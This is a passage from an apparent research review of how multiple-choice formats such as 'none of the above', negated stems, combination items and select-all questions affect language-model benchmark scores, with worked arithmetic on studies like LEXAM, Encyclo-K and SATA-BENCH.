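Wang and colleagues then turned each option into a separate true/false question. The models usually accepted the right options, but they also accepted many wrong ones. On MMLU questions, GPT-4o correctly rejected 73.0% of the wrong options, and Llama 3 70B only 41.7%. At those rates, if each judgment were independent, GPT-4o would reject three wrong options about 39% of the time (0.73³) and Llama about 7%. Both models chose "none of the above" more often than that, so comparing the options side by side may help them reject wrong ones. Even so, their tendency to accept wrong options is more than large enough to account for the loss.

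Wang and colleagues ran two further tests on questions that a model had originally got wrong. In the first, they asked GPT-4o to select every option it considered correct. In the MMLU cases where it selected several options, its selections included the right answer 89.9% of the time and its earlier wrong choice 90.8% of the time. Counting only these cases makes high figures more likely. In the second test, they replaced the wrong choice with meaningless text, and GPT-4o switched to the right answer 41.1% of the time. When it switched, it probably had some knowledge of the right answer but had originally ranked another option above it.

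The weakness of these experiments is again the lack of a reported check for near-correct distractors. Accepting "an embryo" in a true/false question is not much of an error if the definition is loose.

Arithmetic avoids that problem. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models 300 school mathematics problems with numerical options, the last of which was "something else". They checked by hand whether each model's written working was right, separately from the option it chose. The table shows the results when "something else" was the correct answer to every problem.

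| Model | Correct working | Correct option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-3.5 calculated the right number for four in five problems, but then usually chose an option that contradicted it. Models often picked the number closest to their own result, and some repeated the calculation to try to reach a listed number. This is strong evidence of a format effect in these older models, because they had the knowledge to produce the right answer and the wrong numbers they chose could not be defended as correct.

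GPT-4o didn't have this problem. It scored higher than the 92.0% it got on the same questions without any options. It earned some of those points with wrong working, like the earlier student who miscalculated 17 × 6. The effect was much larger on logic problems that involve combining facts from a short story. GPT-4o chose the right option for 83.7% of them, but its reasoning was correct for only 41.8%. Making "none of the above" the correct answer can therefore understate one model's knowledge and overstate another's.

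### Have models learned that "none of the above" is usually wrong?

Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that exam writers often include "none of the others" but seldom make it the right answer. A model that has learned this pattern would avoid the option and could score below the 25% expected from random guessing. Many older models scored below that level, including GPT-3.5 at 9% and Mixtral 8x22B at 16% on the English MMLU.

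Scores below chance don't settle the matter, because a model that always chooses the best of the three ordinary options would also score zero. The wording of the option offers a better test. If models had learned to distrust the familiar phrase, a less familiar one should do less harm. For GPT-3.5, the opposite happened. On Song and colleagues' five-option arithmetic problems, it chose "none of the above" correctly 32.3% of the time, twice as often as "something else". (With 11 options, the wording made almost no difference.)

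Tam and colleagues tested four phrases on three models and got more mixed results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% with "none of the above" and 13.4% with "answer not found". Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did slightly better when the option stated that none of the options was correct. These results are evidence against the idea that models generally avoid the specific words "none of the above".

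Models also fail when "none of the above" is not an option. Another test by Wang and colleagues replaced the right answer with meaningless text and told models they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply to 59.5% of its MMLU questions and chose one of the wrong options for the rest.

Models may instead have learned a broader expectation that one of the substantive options is right. Worked examples can weaken this expectation. When Wang and colleagues showed models examples in which "none of the above" was correct, GPT-3.5's score on MMLU rose from 23.7% to 48.5% and GPT-4o's from 60.3% to 68.6%. The examples did not supply the facts needed for the test questions, so the gains suggest that the first scores understated the models' knowledge. However, Llama 2 13B's score fell from 17.2% to 6.7%.

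Training has a similar effect, but it also has a drawback. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on its own answers to MMLU training questions, including versions with "none of the above" as the correct answer and as a wrong answer. In one method, the model learned only from correct answers. In the other, direct preference optimisation, it learned from pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The comparison model had trained only on questions without the option.

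| MMLU questions | Comparison model | Trained on correct answers | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" as key | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" as distractor | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

Training on pairs raised scores by 29.2 points where the option was correct and lowered them by 9.4 points where it was wrong. The same trade-off appeared on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training. Scores there rose from 18.2% to 38.9% when the option was correct and fell from 39.0% to 30.0% when it was wrong.

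Whether this is an improvement depends on how often "none of the above" is correct. On a four-option MMLU test where it is the correct answer a quarter of the time and a distractor otherwise, the 29.2-point gain and the 9.4-point loss would nearly cancel, leaving an overall gain of about a quarter of a point (0.25 × 29.2 − 0.75 × 9.4). Much of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the option more readily rather than from better recognizing when it applies.

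Of the four explanations, the one with the most direct support is that models choose the best available option. They would be more likely to do this if they expected the list to contain the answer. Ambiguous items lower scores further wherever researchers didn't remove them. Memorisation may contribute too, but the replacement experiments can't show how much, because a model can work out the answer itself and still fail them.

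### Do newer models still do this?

In the 2025 experiments, the models trained to reason at length before answering had the smallest drops in score. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did best on the medical questions and had the smallest percentage losses on the English MMLU. The MMLU comparison probably exaggerates their advantage, because Sánchez Salido and colleagues asked every model to give only the letter of its answer, so the others could not work through the options first.

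Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning is less effective. Elhady and colleagues tested 14 models on three versions of MMLU, and the models lost an average of 5.2 points with written reasoning and 5.6 without. Losses varied widely between models. With written reasoning, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 14.6 points, while the version trained to follow instructions lost 1.7. Two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost 2.0 and 2.5.

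Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They deleted the right answer from ten-option mathematics questions and removed questions where an equivalent or ambiguous option might remain, leaving 1,118. They told models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid, rather than listing "none of the above" as an option. Models lost one point for a wrong choice and had no penalty for abstaining.

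Kim and Jung also looked at just the questions that a model had answered correctly in every run before the deletion, to separate not knowing the answer from failing to reject all the listed options.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Wrong choices after deletion, on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
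| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

The newer models still chose a wrong answer to between a tenth and a fifth of the problems they could reliably solve. This failure rate is much lower than GPT-3.5's on arithmetic, though the problems are much harder. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous options that the filter missed.

When the prompt explained the penalty but didn't mention that the list might contain no valid option, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate of wrong choices rose from 9.1% to 31.2%, and GPT-5 mini's from 12.8% to 23.5%. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect. This again suggests that models treat one of the options as correct unless told otherwise.

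Mathematics is also the subject where older models lost the least, so these figures may be optimistic for other fields. On 340 filtered questions from several MMLU subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had reliably answered. Kim and Jung caution against a direct comparison because the two sets differ in size, subject and number of options. Answers outside mathematics are also harder to verify, so the filter may have worked less well on them.

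*RealFin* (2026) tests models outside mathematics, on finance questions that list "none of the above" as an option. The questions leave out information needed to solve them, so none of the ordinary options is justified. GPT-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V3 both lost a lot of accuracy, especially in Chinese. On the English questions, some other models, including gpt-oss-120b, chose "none of the above" more than 85% of the time, but only 8–30% of their explanations correctly supported it.

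A model that picks "none of the above" whenever it is confused would do well on questions where that option is correct. A test therefore also needs questions where the option is wrong, which would expose the habit. *DialToM* (2026), which tests how well models understand the mental states of people in a dialogue, includes both kinds. Its five models chose the option 53–99% of the time when it was correct and only 0–11% of the time when it was not, so they were clearly responding to the content. Their scores also show that accuracy does not always drop sharply when the option is correct.

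### All of the above

Much less is known about "all of the above". Tam and colleagues added it as a fifth option to the same MMLU questions. Scores on the new version correlated at 0.990 with the original scores, so the models' relative positions barely changed.

This is weak evidence that the option is harmless, even as a distractor, because a uniform drop in scores would leave the correlation at 1. The added option is also easy to reject because the original questions have only one right answer. For example, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth can't all be the capital of Australia.

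The result is even less informative about items where "all of the above" is the key. Every other option in those items has to be true, so a researcher can't create one by swapping a single option. The question has to change too, for example to "Which of these cities is in Australia?", with Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as the other options. The new question tests a different, easier fact, so a fair comparison is harder to construct.

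Evidence from language models on this case is limited. Tam and colleagues didn't test it, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed items with such options before their experiment. The other replacement studies edited or deleted a single option, which can't produce an item of this kind.

The findings on "none of the above" suggest that "all of the above" could either raise or lower scores. A model that looks for the single best option might choose Sydney, because it is the most famous Australian city, and lose the point. A model that accepts statements too readily could easily score well on items where "all of the above" is correct, even if it couldn't tell which cities are in Australia. Llama 3 70B showed this tendency in Wang and colleagues' true/false test on MMLU, where it accepted 97% of the right options but also 58% of the wrong ones. Replacing Perth with Auckland would expose the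 problem, because "all of the above" would then be wrong.

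## Why are questions that combine several statements harder?

A combination item gives one point for several judgements, so a model can lose the whole point through one mistake. Scores on such items would therefore be lower even if combining statements didn't confuse the model.

If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it judges all *n* statements correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. On a question with five statements, a model that is right about 90% of individual statements gets all five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a model that is right about 80% does so 33% of the time. With no change in either model's accuracy on individual statements, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 26.

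A model's errors are seldom independent, because the statements in an item usually concern one topic and mistakes tend to cluster in topics where the model is weak. Suppose a model judges every statement correctly on half the topics and 80% of statements correctly on the other half. Its average is 90%, but it gets all five statements in an item right 66% of the time, rather than the 59% the formula predicts. The formula is still a useful baseline, because a score far below it suggests that something besides the multiplication of errors is lowering accuracy.

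### How a short list of options helps

The formula applies directly when every possible set of statements is available as an answer. Two statements have only four possible sets, so a four-option item can list them all, as MMLU's Moral Scenarios questions do. Five statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible sets. If an item lists only four of them and a model's first answer isn't listed, that answer must be wrong, and the model can choose again.

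Take the model that is right about 90% of statements, and suppose the item's writer picked the three wrong options at random from the 31 wrong sets. The model's first answer is wrong 41% of the time. In 28 of 31 such cases that answer isn't listed, and a random guess then succeeds one time in four. The expected score is 0.59 + 0.41 × 28/31 × 1/4, or about 68%. In general, with *N* = 2ⁿ possible sets and *k* listed options,

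score = *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*ⁿ) × (*N* − *k*) / ((*N* − 1)*k*).

When the item lists every set, *k* equals *N* and the second term disappears.

When the set of statements a model marks as true is not among the options, the model can do better than guess at random by picking the closest option. Suppose statements 1 and 3 are true, but the model also marks statement 4 as true. The options are "1 and 3", "2 and 5", "4 only" and "1, 2, 3 and 5". The model's set differs from "1 and 3" by one statement and from every other option by at least two, so the closest option is the correct one. If the model always picks the closest option and breaks ties at random, its expected score rises to about 85%.

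So a model with the same knowledge could score 59%, 68% or 85% on five-statement items, depending on how many sets the item lists and how the model uses the list. (People make similar use of partial knowledge on the classic answer code.)

### Law exam statements with four to 32 options

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) varied the number of options while keeping the facts the same. They split multiple-choice and true/false questions from University of Zurich law exams from 2016 to 2023 into stems and statements, then recombined the statements into new items. For 385 items with five statements each, they wrote versions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. The stem and the order of the statements stayed the same across versions, and the wrong options were random sets of statements. The 32-option version lists every possible set.

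All seven models tested on the four versions did worse as the number of options grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 68.6% with four options to 51.6%, 45.2% and then 35.6% with 32. Fan and colleagues see these falls as a sign that models rely partly on guessing and spurious signals, and warn that standard multiple-choice tests may overstate what models can do.

Even if combining statements makes none of them harder to judge, scores should fall a lot because a model must judge all five correctly. The 32-option version lists every possible set, so the fifth root of a model's score on it roughly estimates its accuracy per statement. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.356, that estimate is about 0.81. We can use it to calculate what the model should score with four options if, when its own set is missing, it either guesses at random or picks the closest set. The table compares these predictions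 with the actual scores.

| Model | Actual score, 32 options | Implied accuracy per statement | Predicted score, 4 options, random guess | Predicted score, 4 options, closest set | Actual score, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 81% | 50% | 71% | 68.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 80% | 48% | 69% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3% | 77% | 43% | 63% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.9% | 76% | 42% | 62% | 57.5% |
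| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 74% | 39% | 59% | 53.7% |
| o3-mini | 17.0% | 70% | 36% | 53% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.0% | 69% | 35% | 52% | 58.6% |

The four-option scores are all well above the random-guess prediction, and all except DeepSeek-V3's are somewhat below the closest-set prediction. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the closest-set predictions for the four versions are 71%, 56%, 44% and 36%, each within five points of the actual score. These models therefore seem to use the list of options much as a sensible student would. The prompt encouraged this by telling them to reason step by step and explain why each wrong option was wrong.

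When the wrong options are random sets of statements, a model can eliminate most of them with partial knowledge. With five statements, there are 31 wrong sets, and only seven of them agree with the correct set on any two given statements. A model that is sure about two statements and has no idea about the other three can therefore rule out an average of about 2.3 of the three wrong options.

DeepSeek-V3 is the exception. It ranked third of the seven models with four options and last with 32, and its score fell by more than 42 points. The model may have had particular trouble with the longest list. The 32-option version also labelled its options with numbers, because the alphabet has only 26 letters, and this could have made the answers harder to distinguish from the statements. Chance could account for a few points, since the standard errors are about two points with 32 options and two and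 a half with four.

This calculation derives the accuracy per statement from the combined score, so if judging five statements together makes a model worse at judging each one, the estimate already includes that loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro might get 81% of these statements right one at a time, or it might get 90% right and drop to 81% when it judges five at once. The calculation shows that a longer list of options needn't add any confusion, but it can't show whether combining the statements did.

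The estimate also assumes that every statement is equally hard, which is clearly false. With 32 options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.6% on interdisciplinary law and 12.4% on public law, which correspond to about 87% and 66% per statement. A gap of about 20 points per statement therefore becomes a gap of 37 points on whole questions. Because of this variation, the overall estimate of 81% per statement is slightly too high as an average.

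Newer models do better, though still not well. On the main 16-option version of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%. These scores sound poor, but they correspond to about 85% accuracy per statement, if the models pick the closest set when their own is missing. (Human scores are hard to compare, because only two people took a small sample of 30 four-option items on Swiss law. A bachelor's student got 60% right and a doctoral-level lawyer got 80%.)

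The same reasoning may explain why the reasoning models held steady and the other models declined when the 16-option items went from four statements to five. Fan and colleagues suggest that the other models are sensitive to prompt length, but these models may instead have used the options less well. Four statements can be combined in exactly 16 ways, so the four-statement items list every combination, whereas the five-statement items list only half. At 85% accuracy per statement, a model that picks the listed combination closest to its own answer should score 52% on both. A model that guesses at random when its own answer is not listed would score 46% on the five-statement items.

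### Negation makes combination items harder still

Some of the law items ask which statements are incorrect. Every group of models did significantly worse on these negated combination items, and small models scored roughly at chance, about 6% with 16 options. The drop was especially large for reasoning models, a result Fan and colleagues call counterintuitive.

This is less surprising given each group's starting score. Suppose negation lowers every model's accuracy per statement by five points. A model that drops from 85% to 80% then gets all five statements in a question right 33% of the time instead of 44%, a loss of nearly 12 points. A model that drops from 60% to 55% loses less than three points, because it seldom got all five right before. The same difficulty with negation therefore lowers a strong model's score by more points, while a model near chance can hardly fall at all.

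A model may also overlook the negation altogether. If statements 1 and 3 are true and the question asks for the incorrect ones, the answer is 2, 4 and 5. A model that misses the word "incorrect" will choose 1 and 3, which is wrong about all five statements. The closest-set strategy doesn't help, because the right answer is the set farthest from the model's own. A model that made this mistake on one item in five would lose a fifth of its score, which is 10 percentage points if it started at 50% and three if it started at 15%.

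This could explain why reasoning models lose more points than weaker models, but it doesn't show that negation caused the loss. The negated items are not reworded versions of the positive ones, and they may cover harder law. Subjects are unevenly spread in other ways too. In the 385-item set, for example, the English items and the interdisciplinary items appear to be the same 137 questions from an introductory course, so a difference between English and German scores could reflect the difference between introductory and specialised law.

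### Textbook statements alone and together

To find out whether combining statements makes questions harder for reasons beyond the arithmetic, researchers need to know how well a model judges each statement separately. Splitting an existing benchmark doesn't provide that information. Li and colleagues, for example, also split their Chinese benchmark by whether a question listed numbered sub-options, and models did worse on the questions that did. But those questions test different facts from the others, and the statements in them have no separate scores.

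Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Encyclo-K*, measured both. They extracted 21,525 true statements from 62 textbooks and had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite them into plausible false ones. A program then assembled 5,038 questions, each with eight to ten statements and four to eight options. Each option names a set of statements, and the model has to pick the right set.

DeepSeek-R1 judged 69.3% of the individual statements correctly but got only 49.0% of the combined questions right. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 37.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 59.1% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Liang and colleagues attribute these drops to the difficulty of keeping track of several facts at once, finding subtle errors in them and choosing an answer based on those judgements.

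The raw figures make the loss look larger than it is, because guessing succeeds half the time on a true/false judgement but only about 18% of the time on questions with four to eight options. The figures in the table include the usual correction for guessing.

| Model | Single statements, raw | Combined questions, raw | Single statements, corrected | Combined questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
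| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.3% | 49.0% | 39% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.9% | 37.3% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 59.1% | 25.3% | 18% | 9% |

After the correction, DeepSeek-R1's loss of 20 points almost disappears, and the losses of the other two models shrink to about 10 points.

Liang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the statements in each question averaged 64.5%. By the simple formula, a model with that accuracy would judge nine statements correctly only about 2% of the time, yet DeepSeek-R1 answered nearly half of the questions correctly. It could do this because it only had to choose the best of about six listed sets, and even weak evidence about several statements can combine into a good reason to prefer one set.

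For this reason, neither method cleanly measures how much difficulty combining statements adds. The formula assumes that a model must judge every statement correctly, and the correction for guessing ignores partial knowledge. A proper baseline would take the model's judgements of the separate statements, work out which listed option fits them best, and compare that option with the model's answer to the combined question. If the two matched, the combination itself would have added no difficulty.

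It is also unclear why DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.5% on the statements as grouped in questions but 69.3% on the full collection. Liang and colleagues count this as further evidence that the task is hard. But the questions may contain a larger share of false statements than the full collection, which is almost exactly half true. If so, a model that accepts statements too readily would score lower on the questions even if grouping had no effect.

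Longer lists of options lowered scores here too. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 64.1% with four options to 44.9% with ten, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 34.6% to 15.0%. Corrected for guessing, DeepSeek-R1's scores are 52% and 39%, so the lower chance of guessing correctly explains only part of its fall. The rest could come from misjudging individual statements rather than from confusion, because each added wrong set of statements may fit the model's mistaken judgements better than the correct set does.

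Models do better on these questions when they write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3-32B scored 37.3% with reasoning and 27.8% without. Qwen3-14B scored 30.8% with reasoning but 18.0% without, which is no better than guessing. Without reasoning, its replies averaged only 41 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the questions averaged about 3,100, so it evidently didn't work through the statements. The scores don't show whether the gain came from combining the judgements more carefully or from judging each statement better.

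The best models in the comparison, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 62%. Without their scores on the individual statements, we can't tell how many of their errors came from missing knowledge. The items also mix two of the formats in this report, since the program sometimes makes the true statements the correct answer and sometimes the false ones.

### Selecting every correct option

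A multiple-response item doesn't list combinations of options to choose from, so a model can't check its answer against them and must also decide how many options to select. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 such items about reading passages, news, events, toxic language, biomedicine and law. Every item had at least two correct options, and the prompt included this information.

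The best model, OpenAI's o3, selected exactly the right set for only 41.8% of the items, even though 87.5% of the options it selected were correct and it selected 81.2% of all the correct options. Exact matches are less frequent because one wrong decision makes the whole set wrong, and the items have about nine options on average. A model that judged each of nine options independently with 91% accuracy would get only about 42% of the sets exactly right.

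Three experiments help to separate the arithmetic from the rest. Xu and colleagues ran them on three models and averaged the results.

| Version of the task | Items fully correct |
|---|---|
| Select every correct option | 33.0% |
| The same, with instructions to examine each option in turn | 30.5% |
| Separate single-answer questions, all of which must be right | 45.5% |
| Select every correct option, given the number of correct options | 54.0% |

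The third row is the most useful because its scoring still requires the model to get everything right. An item with three correct options and six wrong ones becomes three questions, each with one correct option and the same six wrong ones, and the model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. The score rose by 12.5 points even though the chance of an error still compounded across the three questions. That gain is a reasonable estimate of how much the select-all format itself lowered these models' scores, apart from the effect of compounding errors.

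The comparison is imperfect because the single-answer questions also require less. The model only has to find the best of seven options, which it can do without determining that any option is true, as the previous section described. To select every correct option, a model needs a standard for what counts as correct. Some of the 12.5 points may therefore reflect a real gap in the model's judgement rather than trouble with the format.

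Most of the remaining loss in the split version could still come from having to answer several questions correctly to get one item fully right. The items have 3.55 correct options on average, so a model that answered 80% of the single-answer questions correctly would get about 45% of the items fully right.

Giving the number of correct options helped even more, raising the score by 21 points. Suppose a model ranks the three correct options above the other six but selects only the first two. It earns nothing under exact-match scoring, but if told that three options are correct, it would also select the third and earn full credit. The hint does cut the number of possible answers from 502 to 84, but random guessing would still succeed only about 1% of the time, so luck can't explain a gain of 21 points. In many of these cases, the models must have ranked the options well but selected too many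 or too few.

Most models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B selected about one too few per item. Almost 90% of its selections were correct, but it found only 61% of the correct options and got 17.9% of the items fully right. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have learned to expect one correct answer, because most training and test questions have only one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training. Some of the omissions could also be defensible. For example, how hostile a comment must be to count as a threat is partly a matter of judgement, and a cautious model could set a different threshold from the answer key. Non-expert humans also got only 17.9% of the items fully right.

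The way researchers extract the answer can matter more than the wording of the task. For smaller models, Xu and colleagues used the model's probabilities for the option letters. When they accepted every letter whose probability was above a fixed threshold, Phi-3 7B got 3.0% of the items fully right. When they asked it a separate yes/no question about each option, it got 25.5%. It got 29.3% with a third method, in which it chose one option at a time, could stop after the first choice by picking "none of the above", and had its preference for certain letters adjusted for. The model and the items were the same, so the threshold method must have missed much of what the model could do.

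Separate yes/no questions don't always work better, though. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs got 8.9% of the items fully right with the threshold but only 0.1% with yes/no questions. It answered yes far too often, selecting 90% of the correct options, but only 40% of its selections were correct.

### When only one option is right

The models in the select-all experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on choosing explanations for a set of observations. In some tests, the models answered in two formats. One asked for a single option, and the other allowed several but gave credit only for the exact set.

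In ART, one of these tests, the task is to choose the explanation that best connects two observations from a short story. On a sample of 50 items, the eight language models averaged about 84% when they had to choose one explanation and 75% when they could choose more than one. Squaring *p* to account for two separate judgements predicts a larger fall, to 71%, but the comparison is rough because choosing the better of two explanations is a different task from judging each one.

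Salimi and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct set. If an item has two options and one correct answer, as in the original ART task, a model that selects both gets two-thirds of a point. The average F1 was 82.8%, 7.8 points above the exact-match score, which implies that the models selected both explanations in about 12% of their answers. If they would have been right about four in five of those items when forced to choose one, selecting both explains the whole nine-point loss.

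How often models select both options varies greatly. Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning step by step, scored 92.0% when it could choose only one option and 88.7% when it could choose several, and its F1 score implies it selected both only about 1% of the time. On e-CARE, a two-option test of causal reasoning, the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B got 13.3% exactly right with an F1 of 59.6%, which implies it selected both options in roughly 70% of its answers. However, that model often struggled to follow instructions at all.

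These models selected too many options, whereas most models selected too few on the select-all items, where at least two options were always correct. An instruction that allows several answers can suggest that there should be several. A model that can identify the better explanation can then lose the point by also selecting the other one.

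## How far can these formats move benchmark totals and rankings?

A format can only move a benchmark's total through the items that use it. If a share *s* of the items use the format, and the format effect costs a model *d* points on those items, the total falls by

*s* × *d*.

For two models that lose *d*₁ and *d*₂ points, the gap between their totals changes by

*s* × (*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Tam and colleagues found that "none of the above" is already an option in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 items, or 2.5%. If a model's accuracy on these items fell by 30 points, its total score would fall by only 0.75 points. This probably overstates the effect, because losses that large occur when "none of the above" is the correct answer. If it is correct in a quarter of these items and incorrect in the rest, the average loss based on their experiment would be about 14.5 points, which would lower the total by less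 than 0.4 points.

Rankings on MMLU are hard to change this way too. In the same experiment, Claude 3 Haiku started 0.7 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B but lost 11.7 points more than Llama when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. On a test made up only of such items, Llama would lead by 11 points. If they made up 2.5% of the test, Haiku's lead would shrink by 0.3 points and the order would stay the same.

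These items can distort subject scores much more than benchmark totals, because they are concentrated in certain subjects. They make up 33% of the questions in Conceptual Physics, 22% in Moral Disputes and 19% in Electrical Engineering. A 30-point drop in accuracy on these items would lower a model's Conceptual Physics score by ten points, and anyone comparing subjects might conclude that the model is bad at physics.

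The Korean benchmark KMMLU is at the other extreme. Son and colleagues report that 45.8% of its questions in the humanities and social sciences are negated. A 5-point penalty for negation would lower a model's score in that category by 2.3 points, compared with about one point in science and technology, where 20.5% of the questions are negated. (The 5 points are only an illustration, since models actually scored higher on the negated Korean questions.)

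When 45.8% of questions are negated, the format can account for a small lead. Qwen-72B scored 54.39% in the humanities and social sciences, and Yi-Ko-34B, a model with extra training on Korean text, scored 53.63%. If negation lowers Yi-Ko-34B's accuracy on the negated questions by 1.7 points more than it lowers Qwen-72B's, that accounts for the whole 0.76-point lead.

The Chinese benchmark CMMLU shows the rule at work on real scores. Without worked examples in the prompt, Baichuan-13B-Base was 1.9 points ahead of ChatGPT on questions without negation and 4.5 points behind on negated ones. Since 10.7% of the questions are negated, its overall lead was 1.2 points (0.893 × 1.9 − 0.107 × 4.5). With 30% negated questions the two would have tied, and with the share in the Korean humanities category ChatGPT would have led by a point. (As before, subject matter may explain part of these gaps.)

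### How common are the formats?

The last column of the table shows how much two models' losses would have to differ to cancel a one-point lead. This difference is one divided by the share.

| Benchmark | What researchers counted | Share | How they found it | Difference that cancels a one-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | "None of the above" options | 2.5% | Count of items that list it among the four options | 40 points |
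| SinhalaMMLU | Negated questions | about 3.5% | Search for four phrases | 29 points |
| ArabicMMLU | Negated questions | 5.6% | Search for negation words, with 100 results checked by hand | 18 points |
| CMMLU | Negated questions | 10.7% | Search for negation words | 9 points |
| CommonsenseQA | Any negation | 14.5% | Trained detector | 7 points |
| MedMCQA | Negated questions | 19.8% | Search for five words | 5 points |
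| KMMLU, science and technology | Negated questions | 20.5% | Not stated | 5 points |
| KMMLU, humanities and social sciences | Negated questions | 45.8% | Not stated | 2 points |

The methods differ too much for a strict comparison. The figure for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, comes from Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*. They trained a language model to detect negation, which includes "not" and "never" but also "impossible", "careless" and verbs such as "avoid". The model would flag a question that asks what travellers should have in case of unexpected costs, although the answer, money, would be the same if the costs were expected.

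Hossain and colleagues manually checked 184 CommonsenseQA questions with negation and found that removing the negation would not change the answer in 45.1% of them. The share of questions in which negation matters is therefore closer to 8% than to the 14.5% that contain it. Even fewer questions ask for an exception, because the 8% includes some that ask for the right answer in the ordinary way, such as where a person would live if they wanted no neighbours.

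An inflated share of negated questions isn't a problem if the penalty is measured on the same questions. RoBERTa, an older model that Hossain and colleagues trained on CommonsenseQA, had an F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.60 on questions without negation and 0.53 on questions with it. Among the negated questions, it scored 0.62 where the negation was irrelevant and 0.47 where it mattered. Counting the irrelevant cases nearly doubles the share and roughly halves the penalty, so their product stays about the same. Multiplying a share from a broad search by a penalty measured only on true exception questions would overstate the effect on the benchmark total.

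The share of combination items in a benchmark ranges from very small to 100%. The law, textbook and select-all benchmarks in the previous section consist entirely of combination or multiple-response items, or have versions that do. In those cases *s* is 1, and the total moves by the full format effect. In MMLU, the Moral Scenarios questions ask for a verdict on each of two short stories, with options such as "Wrong, Not wrong". Moral Scenarios is one of 57 subjects, so if every subject counts equally, a 20-point format effect there would move the average by about 0.35 points. An average over items would instead weight the subject by its number of questions.

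### An audit of 12 benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues used their BenchMarker toolkit to look for flawed items on a larger scale, auditing up to 1,000 items from each of 12 English benchmarks. These include MMLU, CommonsenseQA, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text). They also surveyed 39 papers on multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control.

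The toolkit checks for three problems: copies of the item online, clues in the options that let a model answer without the question, and violations of the 19 item-writing rules from nursing education. For the writing rules, a language model judges each item once per rule. Each time, it gets the rule, a definition, three items that break the rule and three that don't, and it must count borderline items as passing.

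To test the judges, Balepur and colleagues labelled 3,419 cases themselves. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with their labels in 82% of cases, compared with 74% for a judge that never found a flaw. Cohen's kappa was 0.53 on these cases and 0.33 on 4,123 existing labels for student exams. For the audit, they picked the best of 23 models for each rule, which should do somewhat better than a single judge.

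Agreement also varied widely by rule, and the rules on the formats discussed here were among the easiest to judge. Command R, an open model, had a kappa of 0.94 for "none of the above", 0.82 for "all of the above", and 0.59 for combination items and for negated stems, which were four of its five highest values. Its lowest was 0.09, for spotting a correct answer that combines elements of the distractors. The audit's judges should be at least as good as Command R on each rule, so their labels for these four formats are more trustworthy than the overall agreement suggests.

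Overall, 83% of the items broke two or more rules, the point at which Tarrant and colleagues call an item unacceptable. This share was 25% for the SAT questions, 64% for MMLU and 100% for HellaSwag. Benchmarks taken from student exams generally had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically.

Balepur and colleagues then gave the items to ten models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and Command families. Mean accuracy was 0.75 on items that broke two or more rules and 0.83 on the rest. The flawed items had lower scores in all 11 benchmarks that contained both kinds, so the mix of benchmarks can't explain the direction of the difference, though it can explain part of its size. The gap was about six points within MMLU (0.77 against 0.83) and about three within ARC, a set of school science questions.

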